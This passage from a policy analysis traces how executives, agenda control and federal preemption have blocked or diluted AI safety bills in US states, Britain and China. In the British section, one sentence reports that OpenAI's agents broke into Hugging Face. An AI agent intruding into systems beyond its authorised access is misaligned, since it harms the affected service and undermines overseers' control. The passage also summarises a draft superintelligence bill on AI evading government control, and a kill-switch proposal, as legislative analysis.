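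Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 shifted regulation towards disclosure and rejected the duty that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Newsom said that year that he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and SB 53 has both, so the bill's sponsors were wrong if they took the veto as a refusal to regulate at all. But they were right that the veto would do harm, because California went another year without a law and then got a much weaker one.

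### Utah's HB 286

Utah shows that a president can help to stop a state bill without any legal power over it. In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing and revenue. Large developers would have had to:

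- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, defined by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- publish and follow a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that children were likely to use;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to the police or another safety agency if lives were in imminent danger.

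A developer could have been fined as much as $1 million the first time it broke these rules and $3 million each time after that. The bill also protected whistleblowers. Like SB 53, it let developers decide when a model was safe enough to release.

The bill would have cost the state little. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated the cost at $105,000 a year, plus $54,800 to get started. A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

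On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*. In it, officials said they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. They raised no legal objection and proposed no amendment. According to Axios' *Scoop*, White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and one had told him that no change would satisfy the administration.

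The memo cannot have first halted the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which lists the bill's progress day by day, shows that the House "circled" the bill, or set it aside, on 5 February, a week before the memo. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* puts the two events in the opposite order, but the dated record is more reliable. Private pressure could still have played a part. If Axios's source was right about the two weeks, the conversations began about when Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside. Fiefia also said later that he had heard the administration's concerns before the memo arrived.

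The memo probably kept the bill from coming back to the floor. Circled bills can return, but this one never did. BillTrack50 (2026) lists its last action as 6 March, when the House filed it among the bills that had not passed. The bill never left the House, although one later news report said it died in the Senate. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating enough confusion and disagreement to doom it.

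Utah's legislative leaders said the administration's concerns about HB 286 were about national security. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, did not explain those concerns when reporters asked (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the objection to a state "telling the federal government" what to do on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). But HB 286 did not tell the federal government what to do. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything in their published documents that might harm national security. If some danger remained, the White House could have asked for a wider exemption.

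General opposition to state rules for AI developers explains the memo better. President Trump had stated that position in his December 2025 executive order, which made an exception for child safety. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). It fits that claim that another of Fiefia's bills, which restricted companion chatbots for minors, cleared the Utah House in the same month. HB 286 also contained child protections, but combined them with duties on frontier developers.

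Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was not the obstacle to HB 286. He responded to the memo by saying that states should be left to regulate AI. By September he was calling for a national framework with whistleblower protection and compulsory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*), both of which had been in HB 286.

Fiefia did not suffer politically for defying the White House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, though that does not show that voters cared about the bill. He plans to bring it back next session, and the new version may be stricter. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel in December that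 Utah lawmakers were also considering compulsory audits and ways to stop companies from choosing friendly auditors.

### Florida's stalled bill

The evidence of White House interference is thinner in Florida than in Utah, though news reports often mention the two together. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights", which would have required parental consent for children to use AI chatbots, limited the sale of personal data and stopped companies from using people's likenesses without permission. It was a consumer protection bill and did not deal with catastrophic risk. The state Senate passed it in early 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez then refused to bring it to a vote and told reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

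Perez's refusal and his reasons are on the record, but the claim that the White House asked him to refuse rests on unnamed sources who spoke to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. LifeSiteNews' *White House opposes Florida's proposed AI 'bill of rights'* repeated their account. No memo like Utah's has surfaced. The White House may well have asked, since the administration was doing the same thing in Utah that month, but Perez may not have needed persuading. In WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026), he argued that state laws would protect children only in some states, and the leader of the House Democrats also worried about a patchwork of laws. In March, the bill's sponsor hoped to revive it in a special session.

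In Florida, then, the governor wanted to regulate AI and a legislative leader prevented it.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado

Governors in three other states faced similar bills, so their responses can be compared. The bills grew out of a working group of state legislators from both parties, led by Connecticut senator James Maroney and supported by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, so they are relevant here only as evidence about governors. They would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to avoid treating some groups unfairly.

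| | Virginia HB 2094 | Connecticut SB 2 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Glenn Youngkin, Republican | Ned Lamont, Democrat | Jared Polis, Democrat |
| Legislature | Passed it in 2025 | Senate passed it in 2024 and 2025; House did not vote | Passed it in 2024 |
| Governor's response | Veto, March 2025 | Threatened a veto | Signed it, with reservations |
| Later events | Legislators dropped more than a dozen AI bills in 2026 | Lamont signed a different bill, SB 5, in 2026 | Legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 |

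Youngkin wrote that the Virginia bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state and burden small firms most. Like Newsom, he preferred his own administration's work on AI, which included a task force. Lamont worried that Connecticut would get ahead of other states and drive companies away. His threat of a veto was enough to stop the 2024 bill, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

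Youngkin and Lamont objected, mostly on economic grounds, to bills that regulated AI according to where companies used it, regardless of the model's size. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for not considering where AI was used. A drafter who redesigned an AI safety bill to meet his complaint would therefore have had little reason to expect other governors to be more receptive.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI act, but its original duties never came into force. When he signed it, he told legislators he had reservations and urged them to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. Trump's executive order then singled out the law by name, and xAI challenged it in court with the Justice Department's support. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had endorsed SB 1047 two years earlier, so support for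 a law on catastrophic risk evidently does not carry over to other kinds of AI regulation.

Later events in Virginia weaken the case for blaming governors. After Youngkin left office in January 2026, Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship, but they shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills that year. They did so partly because they feared losing federal broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. The departure of a hostile governor did not produce a law, though pressure from the president may have been part of the reason.

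### How much executive resistance explains

In nearly all of these cases, the executive who objected cited innovation, investment or the burden of differing state laws. Party made little difference. Newsom and Lamont are Democrats, Youngkin and Trump are Republicans, and two other Republicans, Governors Cox and DeSantis, wanted more regulation than their legislatures delivered. The objections were often negotiable, and California, Connecticut and Colorado all later adopted a different law under the same governor. With the Utah memo, by contrast, White House officials refused to say what would satisfy them.

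The burden of running a new law seems to be the least important reason for blocking one. Utah's bill would have cost the state less than the salary of one senior AI engineer, and the White House would have had no part in running it. Concern about jobs and revenue fits the governors' behaviour much better, although governors who cared only about those would have had little reason to sign SB 53 or the Illinois law.

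Governors signed all three state AI safety laws that existed by July 2026. Those signatures are the main evidence against treating executive resistance as a general cause of failure. Most of the other frontier safety bills introduced that year failed without reaching a governor. A veto threat can stop a bill before it reaches the governor, as it did in Connecticut, but anyone who blames a governor for a bill that died in committee should have evidence of such a threat.

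The vote in the legislature may also overstate legislators' support for a bill. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and about 16 of its 80 members did not vote. California legislators often decline to vote when they want to withhold support without openly opposing a colleague. Some who voted yes may also have expected Newsom to veto the bill, so they could please its supporters at little risk. If many did, the veto only revealed opposition that already existed in the legislature.

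A governor's own views are also hard to separate from the industry's. Newsom vetoed a bill that most large AI companies opposed or criticised, and signed one that was much easier for them to accept. He could have done so because he was following the companies or because he had independently decided that disclosure was enough. It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if a governor vetoed a strict safety bill that the leading developers had endorsed, or signed one over their united opposition, but neither had happened by July 2026. Even the Illinois audit law, the strictest of the three, had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

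## Drafts that governments never bring to a vote: Britain and China

British ministers can stop a draft law by never giving it time in Parliament. Political scientists call this agenda control, meaning the power to decide what a legislature votes on. A minister who uses it doesn't have to argue that the draft is bad, and can even praise it. A governor who vetoes a bill, by contrast, has to do so in public and usually gives reasons that the bill's supporters can answer.

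Ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons. Ordinary MPs get 13 Fridays in a normal session for their own bills, called private members' bills, and MPs who win a ballot go first. When time runs out on a Friday, a single MP can call out "object" to block a bill that the House has not yet debated. A bill that ministers dislike can therefore die without a vote even if most MPs would have supported it. The House of Lords has more time for its members' bills, but a bill that passes there still needs time in the Commons.

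### The Law Commission's record

The Law Commission of England and Wales offers the best measure of how agenda control affects expert drafts. Parliament created this independent body in 1965 to keep the law under review. Its five commissioners, chaired by a senior judge, consult the public and usually deliver a report with a draft bill attached. Ministers approve the commission's programme in advance and refer extra subjects to it, so its drafts should be easier to enact than drafts that nobody in government requested.

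Teasdale compiled the figures below up to 2021 in *Implementation of Law Reform Proposals in the United Kingdom* (2021). The last row comes from the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

| By 31 March | Reports since 1965 | Implemented in whole or part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 185 | 125 | 68% |
| 2012 | 191 | 131 | 69% |
| 2016 | 217 | 143 | 66% |
| 2021 | 243 | 155 | 64% |
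| 2026 | 262 | 171 | 65% |

Teasdale also mentions a peak of 73% in early 2013, but his own table gives 68% for that year.

The shares barely move because they cover everything since 1965. Between March 2010 and March 2021 the commission published 58 reports, while the number implemented rose by 30. Implementation therefore kept up with only

30 / 58 ≈ 52%

of the commission's output. It did much better in the next five years, with 16 more reports implemented and 19 published, although the latest count includes reports that the government has accepted and is still implementing.

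Even 52% is higher than the highest average adoption rate per American state that is consistent with the Uniform Law Commission's record on uniform acts. But ministers had approved the subjects of these British reports beforehand, so the failures need explaining.

By March 2026 ministers had openly rejected only 31 of the unimplemented reports. Another 44 were pending. Ministers had accepted at least some of the recommendations in 25 of these and had not responded to the other 19. They had accepted six more reports but later decided not to implement them.

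### "No parliamentary time"

Teasdale found that some reports failed because events had overtaken them, they had become politically uncomfortable, or they seemed too technical to interest ministers. The most common explanation was a lack of staff or parliamentary time. For example, the government declined for now to put forward a draft law on surrogacy that the commission had published in March 2023. In the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), the government supported surrogacy in general but said it had limited time for new legislation.

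Parliamentary time is scarce, but when a lack of time is given as the reason for not taking up a bill, ministers have usually preferred to use the time for something else. Research for the commission in 1994 found that its bills took up very little time on the floor of either House. Parliament passed only 25 statutes in each of 2011 and 2012, compared with 46 in 2010, yet the number of implemented reports rose by just five between March 2011 and March 2013. If a shortage of time had been the main obstacle, that number should have risen much more.

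The House of Lords has tried to reduce the time that Law Commission bills take on the floor of the House. Under a procedure it made permanent in 2010, the main opening debate on such a bill can take place elsewhere. Twelve bills had used the procedure by March 2026, on subjects such as insurance, trusts and arbitration. To qualify, a bill generally needs the parties' official spokespeople to support it in principle, so an AI safety bill would probably not qualify while ministers opposed it.

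### What happened to the reports to Parliament

The Law Commission Act 2009 tried to embarrass governments that fail to act on the commission's proposals. Every year the Lord Chancellor, who is also the justice secretary, must tell Parliament which proposals the government has implemented and which it has not, and give reasons for any decision not to implement one. Under a March 2010 agreement, a minister must also declare a "serious intention" to reform the law before the commission starts a project. After the commission reports, the minister must give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year. The Act sets no penalty for a minister who ignores these duties.

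The Ministry of Justice has produced ten reports for sixteen reporting years. It published five between 2011 and 2015, one in January 2017 and one in July 2018, then stopped for several years. The eighth report covered the five years from January 2018, and the ninth covered the year to January 2024. The tenth, published in February 2026, covers the period from January 2025.

The government often gave thin reasons for rejecting the commission's proposals. The commission's 174-page report on landlords' and tenants' duties to repair property made 32 recommendations. The ministry dismissed them in two sentences, saying that the problems were not serious enough to need legislation, which Teasdale calls "an opinion not a reason".

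Ministers could also avoid giving reasons by not deciding. The number of reports awaiting a decision rose from eight in 2013–14 to 24 in 2017–18. The tenth report's entry under "Decisions taken not to implement" is "Nil", but the report lists 20 projects still awaiting a decision, including one on ending tenancies that the commission finished in 2006. The duty to explain refusals may have encouraged ministers to put off deciding.

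Scotland did better between 2010 and 2021, although its ministers had no legal duty to report on their progress. The share of Scottish Law Commission reports implemented by the Scottish Parliament never fell below 83% in that period. The willingness of the government in office seems to matter more than a reporting duty.

### Britain's promised AI bill

The Law Commission has no project on catastrophic risk from AI, though its current programme includes product liability and automated decisions by public bodies. The main proposal for regulating frontier AI came from the government. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July and repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the coming parliamentary session. Later that year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary,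 said the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the state's AI Safety Institute more independent of ministers.

No bill followed. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that neither a draft due at the end of 2024 nor a consultation due in late 2025 had appeared by March 2026. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and there was still no sign of the bill in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

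Ministers never announced that they had abandoned the AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when a peer asked about superintelligence that autumn, a minister replied that existing rules already regulated AI. Public opposition can't explain the delay. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which 96% wanted audits of powerful AI systems and 90% wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models.

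In October 2026 the government took a narrower approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would cover loss of control over AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. The reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

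### Three drafts from outside government

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have required companies that developed or used AI to appoint a responsible officer, and developers to disclose what third-party data they trained on and accept outside audits. It would not have banned the release of dangerous models.

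Holmes told the Lords that it was "time to legislate and to lead", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament closed for the general election before the Commons could consider it. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only the first reading, a formality without debate. Unfinished private members' bills die when a session ends.

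The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a draft in April 2024 that dealt only with AI at work. Employers would have had to assess the risks of AI systems before using them to make important decisions about staff. Workers could have demanded an explanation and a human review. In discrimination cases, the employer would have had to prove that its system had not discriminated. Labour, which trade unions founded and still help to fund, took office three months later, but it did not bring the TUC's draft to a vote, and its Employment Rights Act 2025 left these proposals out.

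The strictest British draft is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can disable or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

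The draft also covers work that might lead to superintelligence. The largest suppliers of computing power would have to keep customer records and report to the government. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulating people without meaningful human direction. Automated AI research, in which AI systems largely run the development of other AI systems, would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

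These rules would affect much more than a future superintelligence. If a developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume that the work had created a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had handled that risk unreasonably. But models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so fairly ordinary work at Google DeepMind in London could come close to a crime. Development wholly abroad would stay legal, so the draft requires the government to seek a worldwide treaty and hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year.

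Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Burnham to support it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government refused but was considering narrower national security measures. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November, but without government support it had very little chance of getting further.

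Agenda control may not be the only obstacle to the bill becoming law. The signatories made up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, and many of the others might have voted against life sentences for AI research. When a government denies a bill time, nobody finds out how much support it has.

Amending a government bill partly avoids this problem, because ministers have already found time for the bill. Sobel and ControlAI tried this with a proposal for an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, but it had to respond to the proposal.

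### China's expert drafts

In China, the Communist Party leadership and the central government (the State Council) largely decide which drafts reach the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The NPC's standing committee, which passes most laws, very rarely votes a draft down, so a draft's fate is nearly always settled before the vote.

A group led by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), published a *Model Artificial Intelligence Law* in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. The model law's central mechanism is a "negative list", a term borrowed from China's rules on foreign investment. A national AI regulator would list the products and services that could do the most harm to national security or the public interest if someone attacked or misused them. Companies would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the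 list, but would only have to register everything else with the regulator.

The group offered its text as a reference for lawmakers. It wanted one national regulator to replace several overlapping ones, and wanted to limit advance approval to the riskiest systems so that other developers would know which rules applied to them. The permit resembles the one in CAIP's drafts, but the regulator would decide which types of products and services needed one, without using a fixed computing threshold.

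Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led a rival group of scholars, who published their own draft in March 2024. They emphasized helping the industry more, for instance by letting developers train models on copyrighted material under certain conditions. They proposed extra safety duties for "critical AI" in place of the negative list. This category would include systems used in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's rights, and general-purpose models above certain levels of computing power, size or use. On frontier models, their approach is closer to SB 53 than to CAIP's licensing system.

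Official plans at first seemed to favour a general AI law. The State Council included one in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, among the drafts it was preparing to submit to the standing committee, but no official draft appeared. In its 2025 plan, the State Council omitted the law and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The standing committee had been more cautious from the start. In its five-year plan of September 2023, it mentioned AI as a subject for legislation but did not list an AI law among the bills it expected to consider.

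Chinese supporters of narrower rules argue that AI changes too quickly for a general law, since ministries can revise a regulation much faster than the legislature can amend a statute. They also fear that broad duties would slow Chinese companies competing with American ones, a concern that grew after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The first argument is weak against the CASS draft, because the regulator could have updated the negative list without a new law, but the concern about competition applies to any serious permit system.

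Chinese officials also had less need for a new law. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, officials can delay a launch by not completing the registration. But these rules mostly concern the content a system produces for its users, and would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

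### Whether shelved drafts shaped later rules

A draft that never gets a vote can still supply material for other laws. Ministers often use the Law Commission's work this way. The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 took provisions from at least six of the commission's projects, on subjects from search warrants to child abduction. The commission's 2020 report on official secrets informed the National Security Act 2023, but in 2026 the government had still not decided on the report's proposals about leaks. Ministers picked the parts they wanted, which is a form of diluted adoption.

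There is some sign of the same thing with ControlAI's campaign. The September letter to Burnham had also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and warned about AI systems improving themselves without human control, the kind of research that ControlAI's draft would ban. But the agreement he proposed would aim to keep humans in control of AI and would not ban superintelligence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the heads of AI companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which probably did more to change ministers' minds than any draft.

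It is plausible that the Chinese drafts influenced official rules, but hard to prove. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) describes how ideas from scholars and think tanks enter official rules. The scholars behind both AI drafts belong to the circles that officials consult. But the government issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, a month before the first CASS draft, so the draft cannot have been their source. If anything, the scholars built on registration duties that already existed.

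In October 2025 the standing committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect in January 2026 and commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. Both groups of scholars had proposed such measures, but the party leadership had too, so the overlap is weak evidence of the scholars' influence. The article does not include a negative list, permits or special duties for critical AI.

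## State opposition to national AI statutes

A national AI safety statute in the United States has to account for existing state laws, whereas a draft law in Britain needs the support of only one government. State officials from both parties have fought nearly every proposal to override state AI laws. Congress dropped two such proposals in 2025. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the leading House bill, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

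Companies usually ask for preemption in return for accepting federal duties. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all called for national standards in place of fifty sets of rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If a federal law is a ceiling, it replaces state AI laws, and a company saves money whenever the federal law costs less to comply with. If it is a floor, the company must comply with both, so it saves money only if the federal law leads states to stop passing their own.

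States, unlike companies, prefer a federal floor to a ceiling. A floor only prevents them from setting weaker rules than Congress, while a ceiling prevents them from setting stricter ones. Congress may also block state rules on some subjects without setting any of its own. If drafters leave out preemption, companies have little reason to support a national statute, but including it turns state officials against the statute.

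### Illinois's audit under a floor and under a ceiling

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have independent auditors check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If Congress passed a law requiring safety frameworks but no audits, the Illinois requirement would survive only if the federal law let states set stricter rules. Developers would then have to comply with both laws. If the federal law instead barred states from adding any requirements on the subject, Illinois couldn't enforce its audit requirement, and no developer would have to hire an auditor.

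Suppose the federal law requires much the same audit. At first, Illinois loses little under a ceiling. But if its legislators decided in 2030 that auditors should also judge whether the frameworks were any good, they could pass that rule under a floor but would have to wait for Congress under a ceiling. Much of what a state gives up under a ceiling is the power to respond to problems nobody has seen yet, so Congress can't fully make up for the loss by copying the state's current law.

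A federal floor can be hard to apply because it is not always clear whether the state or federal law is stricter. A state's audit rule might cover more companies than the federal one but carry lower fines. Judges would probably have to settle such cases one at a time.

### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Forty attorneys general objected that month, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

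The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is weaker evidence of support for those laws than it looks. The moratorium would have blocked state rules for a decade without replacing them with federal ones, and senators had little reason to defend a provision that was about to fail. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and by September 2026 he was negotiating another bill that would override state laws.

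Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill. This time 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists some of the state laws they wanted to protect, including rules on rent-setting software, spam calls and telling people when they are dealing with an AI. Negotiators left preemption out of the text they released on 7 December.

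Four days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the US Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. According to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the order cites existing statutes, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, as a way around the limits on presidential power.

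The FTC followed in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law before courts decided the lawsuits against it, so they have not ruled on the administration's theory there.

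On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state rules. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in the states with the strictest AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Unlike the moratorium and the executive order, the bills that followed in Congress would impose federal safety duties as well as override state rules.

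### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

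The draft also covered laws that had little to do with catastrophes. Lori Trahan's office (2026) named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and objected that it applied to start-ups and open-source projects as well as the largest companies. The draft would also have replaced part of California's law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video with voluntary standards written by a federal agency, which gave a clear example to critics who said that preemption would weaken protection.

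The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety part. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three Republicans and three Democrats as its first sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
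|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
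| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The article also notes that the June draft exempted companies with little revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft. The July bill closed that gap by setting no minimum revenue for the lowest tier.

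The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation finds that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

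The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Companies could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. The bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would probably have liked that provision after the administration's improvised release blocks that summer.

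No state law goes as far as the bill. Officials in California, New York and Illinois can't stop the release of an AI system, so the bill would have created considerably more safety regulation than it displaced.

### What Section 9(b) would have taken from the states

In exchange, Section 9(b) would have barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. Representative Lori Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would also have covered Utah's HB 286, except for that bill's child protections. States would have kept their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases.

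The July bill would preempt fewer laws than the June draft, but it dropped the three-year limit, making the preemption permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to this change in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objected that preemption would start at once, while the federal system of private verification would take years to set up.

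ARI was right about the gap, though its length depends on the duty. If Congress had enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, California would have lost its power to enforce its framework rule that day, while the federal duty to publish a framework could have taken up to a year to apply. But the first yearly federal audits would have been due by March 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin, so there would have been little or no gap in audits there.

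Unlike state legislators, state attorneys general would have kept a role under the federal act and might even have gained from it. Any who opted in could have sued for up to $1 million per violation per day, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For a breach that lasts 30 days, an attorney general could have sought up to 30 times as much under the federal act.

Section 9(b) was loosely worded in several places. The bill did not define "new", so California could have argued that duties already in force were not new. One part of the incident clause covered any safety or security incident involving an AI model, even if it was not catastrophic. A company might have used that part to challenge a state law such as one on reporting errors by medical chatbots. ARI had a similar worry about laws that protect patients and consumers.

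The clause may also have missed the strictest kind of state law. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban is not a requirement for disclosure, audits or incident reports. Read literally, the clause would have let a state pass such a ban but not require developers to publish a safety framework. Companies would have argued in court that the ban obstructed the federal scheme, and they might well have won. Still, it seems unlikely that the sponsors intended to allow such bans.

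### Objections from state officials

State officials have mostly objected in joint letters, nearly all of them signed by members of both parties.

| Date | Signatories | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | Ten-year moratorium |
| November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | Preemption in the defence bill |
| December 2025 | 23 attorneys general | Preemption by the Federal Communications Commission |
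| March 2026 | More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states | White House pressure on Utah and other states |
| June 2026 | 203 legislators from 42 states | Three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act |

In the December letter, described in National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025), state attorneys general argued that the FCC lacked the legal authority to override state AI laws. The other letters were more about politics and policy. The Republican legislators told Trump that freezing state policy risked "infringing on states' rights", according to Mintz. They also wanted to hold the technology industry accountable, as did Democrats in the other coalitions.

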